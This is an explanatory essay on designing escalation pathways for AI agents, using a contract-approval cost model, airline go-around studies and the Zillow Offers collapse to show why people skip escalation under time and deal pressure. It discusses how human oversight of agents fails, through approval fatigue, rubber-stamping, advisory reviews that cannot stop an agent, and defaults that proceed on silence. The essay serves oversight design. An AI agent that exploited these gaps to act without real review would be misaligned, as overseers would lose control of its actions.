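# Escalation pathways for AI agents: why people leave them unused under time and deal pressure, and how to design ones they use

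## What an escalation pathway is and when people decline to use it

An escalation pathway is a way to bring an AI system's doubtful action or recommendation to a person with the authority and time to stop or change it. These pathways matter most for AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending payments. An agent's mistake can take effect immediately, so a later objection may do little good. Many pathways formally exist, but people seldom use them when a deadline or a deal is at stake.

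Suppose a software company's financial quarter closes in an hour. An AI agent has compared the final draft of a customer's contract with the company's standard terms and recommends signing. If the account manager clicks "approve", the agent will send the signed contract. She has noticed that the clause limiting the company's liability is worded differently from the usual one, though the agent's summary describes the difference as minor. She is not a lawyer and may be wrong. Her commission for the quarter depends on this contract.

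### The parts of a pathway

Whether her doubt has any effect depends on six parts of the pathway: the trigger, the route, the recipient, the recipient's authority, the deadline and the default on silence.

The trigger is the condition that calls for escalation. Here it could be any change to a liability clause, a contract value above a set sum, or a stated doubt. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, proposes human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also includes signs that an agent's whole course of action is drifting. If a written rule names liability clauses, the account manager does not have to decide whether her unease justifies disturbing someone at that hour.

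The route is the channel that carries the question, such as a button beside "approve", and the recipient is the person who receives it, such as a lawyer on duty. The recipient also needs the power to change the outcome. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks for "authority, discretion and competence" to alter a decision before it applies. A lawyer who can only attach a comment lacks that authority. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent remains able to act, from an effective gate, which enforces the rejection at the point of execution. In the contract case, the lawyer's refusal has to stop the contract from being sent.

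The deadline is the time by which the recipient must answer, and the default on silence is whether the system proceeds, waits or stops if nobody answers. Under the definition of escalation in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent suspends its work until the higher authority responds. IMDA recommends denying the action when human supervisors are unreachable. A company that adopts these rules accepts that some contracts will miss the end of the quarter and count towards the next one.

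*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also requires that the deadline allow more time than a competent reviewer needs. Where that isn't possible, the action should be governed by limits set in advance rather than sent to a queue for human approval. If a lawyer needs two hours to read a contract, and it is escalated at eleven o'clock with an answer due at midnight, any approval will rest on very little review.

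The account manager has four options. She can approve the recommendation. She can override it by rejecting or changing it on her own authority, for instance by restoring the standard clause, but this requires her to trust her own judgement over the agent's. She can escalate by passing the decision to the lawyer, and she needs only a doubt to do so. Or she can stop the agent's work on this contract, or on every contract, before anyone knows whether it has made a mistake.

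The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for an escalation mechanism, with a documented tie-breaker, for cases where a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. It separately calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the entire system without risk of reprisal.

An agent can also escalate to a person. The contract agent could report that the liability clause falls outside the terms it knows and hold the draft until the lawyer replies. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule that the agent should ask when its estimated chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is under 75%. An agent has no commission to lose, so it avoids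 part of the account manager's difficulty. But the rule is only as good as the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) adds that a system that detects high uncertainty may still carry on if it lacks an explicit mechanism for handing over.

### Why an employee with a doubt may say nothing

Time pressure means that pausing could do harm or that there is too little time to examine a case. Deal pressure comes from a transaction, a sales target, a release date or a competitor, and it rewards completion and penalises delay. The two often coincide at the end of a quarter, but either can occur alone. For example, a nurse with a failing patient is under time pressure but has no deal to close, while a salesperson may want nothing to disturb a sale even with three weeks left to complete it.

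Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, describes it as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. The bias is hard to train away because relying on a system with a good record is usually sensible.

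Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as they answer many similar approval prompts. Each prompt is a request to allow one action before the agent carries it out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve and keep approving prompts so that the agent can continue. On her fortieth contract of the day, the account manager might have missed the altered clause.

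She did see it, though, and a simple cost model shows why she may still keep quiet. The model is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Let p be the chance that the agent's recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a review catches the error, L the loss if the company acts on it, and C the cost of the delay. The company gains from escalation if

p × d × L > C

With p = 2%, d = 60% and L = $500,000, the expected saving is $6,000. If the delay costs $1,000, the company gains $5,000 on average if she speaks, so it would want her to.

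Her own calculation is different. Suppose she bears 1% of the loss from a bad contract, through a smaller bonus or a poor appraisal. Escalating is then worth 1% of $6,000 to her, or $60. But it also carries a 20% chance that the signature slips past midnight and she loses a $2,000 commission, an expected cost of $400, so she stays silent. The company would still get most of the benefit if the contract were signed the next morning, but her commission depends on the date.

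At these figures, the company would want to hear any doubt that puts the chance of error above about 0.3%, but the account manager gains by speaking up only if she thinks the chance is above 13%. The 2% is an average over all the agent's recommendations. An odd liability clause might well raise it to 10% for this contract, but she would still lose money by speaking up.

| Case | Company's expected saving | Company's cost of delay | Her expected gain | Her expected cost |
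|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $6,000 | $1,000 | $60 | $400 |
| The odd clause raises p to 10% | $30,000 | $1,000 | $300 | $400 |
| A rushed review lowers d to 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 | $400 |
| The customer may walk away, so C is $10,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $60 | $400 |
| Her chance of losing the commission is 50% | $6,000 | $1,000 | $60 | $1,000 |

Time pressure lowers d and raises C. A lawyer with ten minutes catches fewer errors than one with a day, and at d = 10% the company's saving only just covers the cost of the delay. A real deadline also makes waiting more expensive. If the customer may walk away at midnight and that risk costs the company an expected $10,000, the company is better off without the escalation, so a person who signs without asking has not necessarily made a mistake.

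Deal pressure mainly affects the employee's side of the calculation, through the size of her commission and the chance of losing it. It can also lower d if the recipient earns a bonus on the same contract. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever performs oversight should not benefit from the approval. Automation bias lowers the employee's estimate of p, and approval fatigue makes her less likely to estimate it at all.

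Some evidence from outside AI supports the commission term. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied a leading vendor of business software whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), Larkin calculated for each deal how much more or less the salesperson would have earned had it closed a quarter earlier or later, then estimated the extra discount given to land it in the better quarter. Salespeople cut prices significantly when the timing raised their commission, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue. Larkin did not study unspoken doubts, so the result supports only the premise that people will make a deal worse for their employer to close it on a date that pays them more. The Baseline Scenario adds that such a scheme may still pay for itself if it makes salespeople work harder,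 so a company might keep the commission and look for another way to protect the person who asks.

The consultancy Bain reports in *How the Best B2B Sales Groups Motivate Smart Pricing Behavior* that leading firms tend to have a process for escalating nonstandard deals, one that can handle the quarter-end surge. This finding is a correlation from a survey and concerns pricing.

Personal costs can also be non-financial. EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. It also describes a case that did not involve a sale. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors had formal authority to change the result. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.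 In the model's terms, those managers raised the advisors' cost of disagreeing but left their formal authority in place.

The account manager would speak up if she bore about 7% of the loss instead of 1%. But making people answer for more of a loss can put blame on those who had little control over it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility when an automated system malfunctions. Blaming the account manager more would make her escalate more often, but it wouldn't give the lawyer more time. Cutting the account manager's chance of losing the commission from 20% to below 3% would also get her to speak up, without the added blame.

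The model leaves out the cost to the company when a reviewer blocks a good contract. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the agent's chance of being right with the overall reliability of the reviewer who takes over. In the contract example, the decision is right 98% of the time without review and 99.2% with it, provided the lawyer never blocks a good contract. Multiplying the difference of 1.2 percentage points by $500,000 gives the same $6,000. If blocking a good contract cost as much as signing a bad one, a lawyer who wrongly blocked about 1% of the good ones would wipe out the company's $5,000 advantage.

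### What a low override rate can mean

To find out whether reviewers are checking an agent's recommendations, companies often start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change. IMDA suggests tracking it and warns that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is nearly always right. With the figures above, account managers who had every contract properly checked would override 1.2% of recommendations, and those who checked nothing would override none. Over 100 contracts, the first group would still have about a 30% chance of recording no overrides.

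*Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes a stricter view, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is fair over a long run of cases, since careful reviewers of 500 contracts would have well under a 1% chance of never finding anything to override, but over a short run it would wrongly fault people who did their job. To use the test, the company must also know the agent's error rate from another source, because overrides cannot be used to measure it if nobody is checking the agent's work.

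A high rejection rate doesn't prove good oversight either, because some rejections may be mistaken. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends considering rejection rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent and a review of individual cases. Likewise, the ICO's early position, as Data Protection Report (2019) summarised it, was that organisations should flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

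An average override rate also doesn't show which cases a reviewer checked properly. In an example from the ICO, a hiring manager prioritizes candidates a tool has scored "green" and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The manager's overall override rate could look acceptable even though the red candidates had no real review.

The catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, is more informative. EDPS lists error detection and override frequency as separate measures. To estimate the catch rate, a company needs errors it already knows about, and Mitchell and colleagues propose planting some in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. They also warn that managers could use such monitoring to evaluate performance. An account manager who expected that would have another personal risk to weigh.

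Counting escalations has the same problem as counting overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not file formal objections because they do not know the procedure or fear disadvantage. If the account manager approves the contract and keeps her doubt to herself, the log will hold the same entry as if she had no doubt.

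## Pilots who land from an unstable approach

The account manager in the contract example had to judge whether her doubt was serious enough to raise. Airline pilots have a written rule for when to break off a landing, the authority to do it without asking anyone, and training in the manoeuvre, yet they break off very few of the landings the rule covers.

An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the correct path to the runway, at a suitable speed and ready to land, so that the pilot needs to make only small corrections. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, published criteria for a stable approach in 2000. Among other things, the landing gear and flaps must be in position, the aircraft must descend no faster than 1,000 feet per minute, and its speed must be no more than 20 knots above the reference speed for landing. Crews must meet all the criteria by 1,000 feet above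 the airport when poor visibility forces them to fly on instruments, and by 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is unstable below that height, they must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and making another attempt. Each airline sets its own criteria and heights, as Zaal notes in a paper for NASA.

According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, crews flying 10,000 approaches would make about 400 unstable ones, break off about 12 of them and land from the other 388.

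### What the two surveys measured

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) tried to find out why pilots land from unstable approaches. They relied on two web surveys by the Presage Group, the consultancy where Curtis worked.

In the first survey, 2,340 pilots from around the world described the minutes before their most recent unstable approach or go-around. About half had experienced both within five years, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other. Comparing these two groups is the most useful part of the study, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was simply more cautious than the other.

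The questions covered nine kinds of awareness: a gut feeling for threats, seeing threats develop, drawing on experience, knowing the aircraft's limits, reading the instruments, adjusting to conditions, knowing the procedures, working with the crew to stay safe, and sensing the company's support for safety. The researchers expected higher scores to go with decisions to go around. In the two randomly assigned groups, this held for seven of the nine. Scores for knowing the aircraft's limits and for sensing the company's support showed no reliable difference.

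| Average answer in the randomly assigned groups | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Gut feeling for threats (1–6) | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Agreed with the company's policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24* |
| General willingness to challenge the crew (1–6) | 4.92 | 4.96* |
| Instability influenced the decision (1–4) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
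| Company pressure influenced the decision (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25* |
| Commercial pressure influenced the decision (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| "Should not have made the decision we did" (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

*No statistically reliable difference.

The gap in perceived risk is large, and Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, call low perceived risk the likely immediate cause of the failure to go around. But the researchers randomised only which event a pilot recalled. They could not randomise the decision itself, and the events differed. Pilots who recalled a go-around were more likely than those who recalled continuing to report wind shear (20% against 13%), poor visual reference (19% against 10%) and a runway contaminated by, for example, water or ice (12% against 6%). Some of those who continued may have perceived less risk because their approaches were less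 risky.

The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, and the pilots knew how they had ended. The random assignment may not have balanced the groups either, since 27% of pilots in one group and 14% in the other flew from bases in Asia.

The second survey, of managers, is weaker. The website had 880 visits, and 164 people completed the questions. The researchers analysed the answers of 128 who had some responsibility for go-around policy or the quality of daily flight operations.

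### Why pilots continued

Unlike the account manager, a pilot has a strong personal reason to avoid a bad outcome, because he is aboard the aircraft. Fear of the employer's reaction probably doesn't keep him from going around either. Only about 4–7% of the pilots in the two groups said their company reprimanded crews for going around, and both groups expected the company to support them if they went around.

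Figuet et al. (2023) estimated that going around burns 350 to 600 kg of fuel in an Airbus A320 and found that later arrivals can suffer delays for up to an hour. Yet pilots gave company and commercial pressure low scores as influences on their decision. They rated pressure from passengers to land higher, at an average of 3.6 to 3.8 out of 6, but the ratings were about the same whether they continued or went around. These are self-reports, and people may not notice or admit such pressure. If the ratings are accurate, the pilots who continued mainly misjudged risk under time pressure, and deal pressure played only a small part.

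Pilots who continued an unstable approach gave most weight to their own experience and their crew's competence. FlightGlobal quotes Richard Meikle of the training company FlightSafety International as saying that going around carries "a bit of a stigma" because pilots learn from the start that good pilots land aeroplanes. Those who continued mostly described a normal landing and seldom reported reduced control on the runway, so they usually saw nothing to contradict their confidence. Many still regretted attempting the landing.

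A second explanation is that pilots find the criteria unrealistic. Smith and colleagues gave 1,754 of the pilots a hypothetical approach with randomly varied wind, runway length and braking conditions, and asked how far the aircraft would have to stray before they would go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to go around at 10 knots above the reference speed. That speed exceeds the researchers' limit, but the Foundation's list of 2000 allows 20 knots. The pilots objected largely to how early the rule applies, since 30–40% would tolerate more than the permitted deviation from the flight path at 1,000 feet, but only about 10% would at 500 feet.

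However, disagreement with the rule does not explain individual decisions well. The two randomly assigned groups agreed with their companies' policies to almost the same degree. Unrealistic criteria may help explain why compliance is so low across the industry, but not why a pilot went around on one day and landed on another.

The two groups differed more in how they communicated in the cockpit. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments. Of the pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued. A more alarming approach would also draw more prompts, so the prompts may not have caused the decisions. Both groups were equally willing, in general, to challenge a colleague.

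Blajev and Curtis also point to procedures under which the monitoring pilot speaks only if something is wrong. Silence can then mean that the approach is stable, or that the monitoring pilot has missed a problem or is afraid to contradict the captain. In all three cases the aircraft continues towards the runway, so the default on silence is to proceed.

Managers seemed to know little about this. Only 32% claimed to know the industry's compliance rate, and the 34 who gave a figure put it at 20% on average. Estimates of their own company's rate averaged 34%. Blajev and Curtis infer that most of these managers were mistaken, but they had no flight data from the companies to check this, and a couple of airlines told them privately that their own compliance was close to 100%. Blajev and Curtis also treat the low response to the survey as evidence of disengagement, though managers may have ignored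 it for other reasons, such as being busy.

The way airlines monitor flights provides firmer evidence. Many set their software to report an approach only when it exceeds more than one limit, although the rule requires a go-around for exceeding just one. Pilots who continued an unstable approach reported little support or criticism from their company afterwards. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, Curtis explains that by "no disincentive" pilots mean they hear nothing either way.

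Blajev and Curtis conclude that the industry has come to accept non-compliance as normal. They call this "normalization of deviance", a term they trace to Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It means that a breach becomes the usual way of working because those in charge tolerate it. The steady 3% rate and the lack of feedback fit this explanation, but it remains an interpretation because each survey collected answers only once and could not show a norm forming over time.

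### What a go-around prevents and what it risks

Blajev and Curtis argue that no other single decision could reduce accidents as much as the decision to go around. They cite an earlier Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway. The study's analysts judged that going around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis do not describe how the analysts judged each case, and the right moment to go around is easier to identify once the outcome is known.

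They then estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents, by multiplying 83% by 65%, the share of accidents that occur during approach and landing. But the 83% applies to runway excursions, which by their own figures make up 33% of accidents. Preventing 83% of those would prevent about 27% of all accidents. The 54% estimate is correct only if go-arounds are just as effective against other landing accidents, and they base that assumption on a separate analysis that put the preventable share above 80%.

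Perfect obedience to the rule at 500 or 1,000 feet would not achieve the 83% either. In the Foundation's data, 52% of landing excursions followed an approach that was stable until the aircraft was over the runway. To prevent those, a pilot would have to go around in the last seconds before touchdown or just after it. *Examining Unstable Approaches*, published by the airlines' trade association IATA, lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

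Go-arounds are also dangerous. A safety forum in 2013 found that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis, citing flight crews, state this as one in ten go-arounds, but the true rate is lower if crews are more likely to report a go-around that went badly. In flight data from more than 1,500 go-arounds, crews exceeded the maximum speed for extended flaps in 2.4% of cases on single-aisle jets and 3.4% on larger ones. Exceeding that speed is only one of the possible hazards.

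Lack of practice contributes to the danger. A short-haul pilot may go around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years, while workers on some assembly lines pull a stop cord as part of their daily routine. The timing of the decision also matters. In a review of 64 investigated go-arounds, which the reviewers did not select at random, crews had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk events and 8% of the moderate-risk ones.

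If crews always obeyed the rule, they would fly 388 more go-arounds per 10,000 approaches than they do now. At a rate of one in ten, about 39 of these would have a potentially hazardous outcome. Full compliance would be safer only if it prevented more harm than the extra go-arounds caused, and nobody in the project measured how many of the 388 landings they would replace carried a serious risk. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when continuing the approach is riskier, and they leave finding that point to future research.

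### Remedies and the later record

Their main proposal separates the definition of a stable approach from the decision to go around. The crew should select the final landing configuration by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500 feet. If they miss either target, they may continue as long as they can still meet the next one. They must go around if the approach is unstable at 300 feet.

The lower limit comes from a worst case in which the engines are idling and the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate. US rules allow up to eight seconds for the engines to produce enough power to climb. In that time the aircraft loses 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet, which leaves a margin of 100 feet. The proposal is stricter about speed, halving the permitted excess to 10 knots. The project's review committee wanted airlines to try the new limits in operation before the Foundation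 adopted them.

To deal with silence, the monitoring pilot would call "stabilized" or "not stabilized" at each height, and would repeat a warning until the crew corrected the problem or went around. Automated alerts could make some of these calls. A Honeywell system, for instance, announces "Unstable" between 450 and 300 feet. Blajev and Curtis suggest that such alerts could be the most effective remedy, because they state a fact and do not require a junior pilot to contradict a senior one, but they report no trial that tests this.

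For managers, they recommend compliance targets, a guarantee that nobody will be blamed for going around, and a non-punitive follow-up of every landing from an unstable approach. If the rule changes when the targets are introduced, an airline could report much better compliance even though its pilots are flying exactly as before. An approach that is unstable at 700 feet in cloud and stable by 500 breaks the old rule but satisfies the new one.

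Later figures show little change. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) combined US flight data with reports from pilots and controllers for 2015 to 2018. Crews went around from 3% of unstable approaches, and from 16% of those that the team classed as egregiously unstable. Crews evidently respond to severity, but they still landed from 84% of the worst approaches, so strict criteria cannot fully explain why they land. Much of the period came before the 2017 recommendations, so these figures are a poor test of them. The team also found that compliance varied widely between airlines, but could not say whether training, culture or something else was responsible.

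Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, tried several of the remedies together. Gronlund's *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* describes how the airline changed its procedures from 2015 with the Presage Group's help. Previously, the monitoring pilot made a silent check at 500 feet and had only one call available, "go around". The new procedure required that pilot to call "stable" or name the deviation at both 500 and 100 feet. Porter also introduced a no-fault policy and monitored the results.

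Go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. This is the most direct evidence that such changes affect behaviour, though the figures come from the airline itself, have no comparison group and include go-arounds for every reason. Compliance is also hard to judge from these figures. If 4% of Porter's approaches were unstable, that would be 40 per 1,000 flights, and at most about 4% of them would have ended in a go-around. But the new procedure seems to let crews keep correcting an approach below 500 feet, so many of those 40 might no longer require a go-around.

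FlightGlobal reports that an association of owners who fly their own Cessna jets has had no runway excursions since it adopted mandatory triggers for going around, which apply all the way down to touchdown. But the article doesn't give the number of flights or the earlier accident rate, and FlightSafety International, which helped with the programme, sells this kind of training.

### How far the case carries over to AI

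A pilot who goes around abandons a plan he is already carrying out. A clear trigger and full authority to act were not enough to make pilots do this. Their position is closer to that of someone who has given an AI agent a task, sees it pass a written limit halfway through, and has to decide whether to stop it, than to that of someone rejecting a machine's recommendation. The study therefore offers no evidence about automation bias.

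The two pilots also sit side by side and face the same danger, while a person who escalates an agent's action may have to reach someone in another office who has not followed the task and will not suffer from a mistake.

The risk of stopping depends on what the agent is doing. Holding a contract before the agent sends it mainly causes delay, but halting an agent partway through moving a company's customer records could leave some records in the old system and some in the new. As with a late go-around, the person may then be right to stop and still cause damage. An earlier checkpoint would have made the same decision safer.

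## Zillow Offers and the pressure to buy houses

In 2021, some employees at Zillow, an American company best known for its property-listing websites, warned that it was paying too much for the houses it bought. Zillow kept buying until autumn and then closed its house-buying business. These employees did speak up, whereas when a pilot continues an unstable approach, the other pilot often says nothing.

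Much of the account of what happened inside Zillow comes from anonymous employees who spoke to reporters and from investors who sued the company. Zillow explains the failure differently, and no court has tried the facts.

### How Zillow checked its prices

Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to make homeowners quick cash offers, carry out light repairs and resell the houses, a business known as iBuying. In the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, Parker and Putzier (2021) explain that Zillow expected to earn its money mainly from fees and services such as title insurance. It intended to make no more than 2% on the resale, so that sellers would not feel cheated.

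With such a thin margin, small pricing errors matter. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow's published estimate of a home's value, the Zestimate, had a median error of 2% for homes already listed for sale and 6.9% for others. On a $350,000 house, 6.9% is about $24,000, while the intended profit was at most $7,000. These figures show why Zillow needed a second opinion on the Zestimate, which was only a starting point for an offer. They don't measure the error in the offers themselves.

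At first, Zillow hired local estate agents to price each house and compared their figure with the algorithm's. A team of property experts at its Seattle headquarters then vetted the offer. Parker and Putzier also describe more than 100 pricing analysts who checked the algorithm's numbers against sales of comparable homes. Their work lowered the risk of overpaying but made it harder to trade many houses quickly and cheaply.

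Bloomberg Businessweek reports that under Rich Barton, who became chief executive in 2019, Zillow reduced the role of the local agents and the Seattle team to get offers out faster. Automation also cut costs, and executives believed that the business had to grow to become profitable. In February 2021, Zillow began to use the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, Judge Zilly (2022) recounts an allegation by investors suing Zillow that this change removed the pricing expert who had adjusted the figure.

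### Project Ketchup

Barton had set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) gives 2024 as the target date. In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 1,856 homes, or about 620 a month. Zillow was well short of its internal target for the year and falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor.

At this point, Zillow's offers were too low because its forecasts had underestimated how fast house prices were rising. Many owners turned it down, and the houses it did buy resold for more than it expected. First-quarter profits on home sales were more than twice the forecast. Someone who attended a management meeting that spring told Parker and Putzier that Joshua Swift, the senior vice president of Zillow Offers, called the situation "code red". Swift declined to comment.

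Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, a name that staff took as a pun on catching up with Opendoor. People familiar with the plan told Parker and Putzier that the company offered well above what its algorithm and analysts considered market value. It coded automatic additions into its pricing system, including a "gross pricing overlay" of up to 7%, or $24,500 on a $350,000 offer. The judge, in a later summary of the complaint, describes purchasing managers raising the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. The two descriptions could both be accurate if managers chose the increase and the software applied it.

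The investors also allege that offers rose by an average of 4–8% across all markets between about the start of June and August. Much of their complaint quotes press reports, so the complaint and the press coverage are often not independent evidence, although the investors' lawyers also interviewed former employees. Zillow has not disputed that the overlays existed. It argued on appeal that it had not revealed its manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, according to a ruling in the *Appendix* to its Supreme Court petition.

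The system routinely overrode analysts whose job was to confirm prices. Some employees complained in meetings and on Slack. Several told Parker and Putzier that managers mostly left these complaints unaddressed or replied that the model was working as intended.

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter, more than twice as many as in the first, and 9,680 in the third, which was still only about 3,200 a month.

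The investors also allege that Zillow planned fewer repairs and paid contractors less, so that it could deduct less for repairs from its offers. Some contractors then refused the work, and unrenovated houses piled up. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time between buying and reselling a house rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Inman, a property news site, summarised a Business Insider report in which an employee put the cost of holding a house at $225 a day. At that rate, the extra 34 days cost $7,650, which is more than the intended profit on a $350,000 house.

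In mid-October Zillow stopped making new offers. Analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, then examined hundreds of Zillow's listings and found that two-thirds were priced below what the company had paid. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business, lay off a quarter of its staff and write down the value of its houses by up to $569 million, or about $30,000 each.

### How much the overlays explain

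Zillow blamed unpredictable prices and limited capacity. Barton told shareholders the algorithm had failed to predict price swings in both directions, and that its error rate was "far more volatile than we ever expected possible". Zillow was already writing down houses by as much as 7% in a market that had cooled only slightly, and a company three or four times the size could face a catastrophic loss. Zillow also said shortages of labour and materials had slowed its renovations.

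Parts of this are well supported. The pandemic changed which homes buyers wanted, and builders across the economy were short of workers. Zillow increased its workforce by 45% in nine months and still could not keep up. Fortune (2022) reports that the market had overheated so much that the algorithm struggled to make accurate predictions, and cites analysts who say the company believed its own inflated numbers.

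Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included current and former employees as well as competitors, said that bad data and faulty code were not to blame. Competitors have a reason to say this, since they sell houses priced by similar software. But Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March. Two other competitors, Opendoor and Offerpad, bought and sold houses in the same market and stayed in business, though both reported net losses that autumn.

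Raising offers was a reasonable decision at the time. In the second quarter Zillow made almost 6% on the average house, and its stated aim was to stay within 2% of breaking even. If resale prices had kept rising at the same pace, paying 4–8% more would have put its results almost exactly in that range. The higher offers became dangerous when price growth slowed and Zillow kept making them.

By autumn Zillow expected to sell its houses at a loss of 5–7%. The investors point out that this is about the size of the overlays. The match suggests that the overlays contributed to the loss, but the slower market and the backlog did too, and without the overlays Zillow would not have bought many of these houses.

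Mike DelPrete, a property-technology analyst, calculated that Zillow's median purchase price in Phoenix rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September. This widely quoted increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 7% overlay cannot produce a 35% rise. Zillow was probably also buying larger or better houses.

Local agents would not always have caught an overpayment either. Agents advised the owners of one Florida house to list it at $440,000 but said it could sell for more. Zillow paid just over $450,000. By November it had cut its asking price three times, to $467,500, still more than it had paid.

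### Overrides that served the deal

People at Zillow overrode the algorithm on a large scale. If the company had counted each overlay as an override, its override rate in the summer of 2021 could have been close to 100%. A supervisor who treated a low override rate as the sign of rubber-stamping would have seen no problem.

Suppose the algorithm values a house at $350,000. An analyst thinks this is 3% too high and lowers it to $339,500. The system then adds 7%, and the company offers the owner about $363,300. A log would show two human interventions, one in each direction, but the offer is still 3.8% above the algorithm's valuation. To see the problem, Zillow would have had to record the direction of every change and whether the final offer still reflected the analyst's correction.

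Executives were entitled to overrule the analysts. An analyst can estimate what a house is worth today, but how much to pay for growth is a business decision. But Zillow noticed low offers much sooner than high ones. When low offers caused it to miss its purchase target, managers held a tense meeting about the shortfall. The cost of high offers appeared only when Zillow resold the houses months later, and in the meantime those offers helped it meet the target. The analysts could have flagged high offers the day they were made, but their corrections no longer reliably reached the seller.

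At Zillow, the deal pressure acted on the people who received the objections, because they were trying to buy more houses. In the account manager's case from the opening example, a commission gave one employee a reason to keep quiet. Neither Parker and Putzier nor Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow punished anyone for objecting.

### Who could have acted on the acceptance rate

One figure could have shown Zillow there was a problem before it resold any houses. A current employee in southern California told Business Insider that the company was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, while executives wanted 50–60%, and that "no one pumped the brakes."

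A high acceptance rate is a warning because homeowners know things about their house that the algorithm doesn't. A commentary in GeekWire explains that homeowners tend to accept offers that are too high and reject offers that are too low. A buyer whose estimates are right on average will still overpay for the houses it gets.

A hypothetical example shows how an overlay changes this. Zillow makes offers on 300 houses. The algorithm overestimates the value of 100 by 5%, gets 100 right and underestimates 100 by 5%. All owners accept an offer above their home's value, half accept an offer equal to it and none accept an offer below it.

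| Algorithm's estimate | Offer without overlay | Owners who accept | Offer with 5% overlay | Owners who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too high | 5% too high | 100 | 10% too high | 100 |
| Correct | Correct | 50 | 5% too high | 100 |
| 5% too low | 5% too low | 0 | Correct | 50 |
| All 300 houses | | 150 (50%) | | 250 (83%) |
| Average overpayment per purchase | 3.3% | | 6% | |

The overlay raises purchases by two-thirds and triples the total overpayment. The acceptance rate jumps within days, long before the first resale. It can also jump for harmless reasons, such as more owners wanting a quick sale, so a high rate is a reason to recheck prices but does not prove they are wrong.

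The 74% figure needs caution because it comes from one anonymous employee, and Zillow declined to comment on the report. Barton told shareholders that only 10% of the people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their home had sold it to Zillow. The two figures cannot describe the same group over the same period. The employee may have meant one region during the busiest weeks, or only owners who reached a final offer.

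If the figure was accurate even for southern California, several people could have noticed it. Local staff saw how many owners said yes, but nothing in the employee's account suggests that they could lower the offers. The pricing analysts could have checked whether the accepted offers were too high, but the system was already overriding them. Executives had the preferred range of 50–60% to compare the figure with, and they could have cut the overlay in a day.

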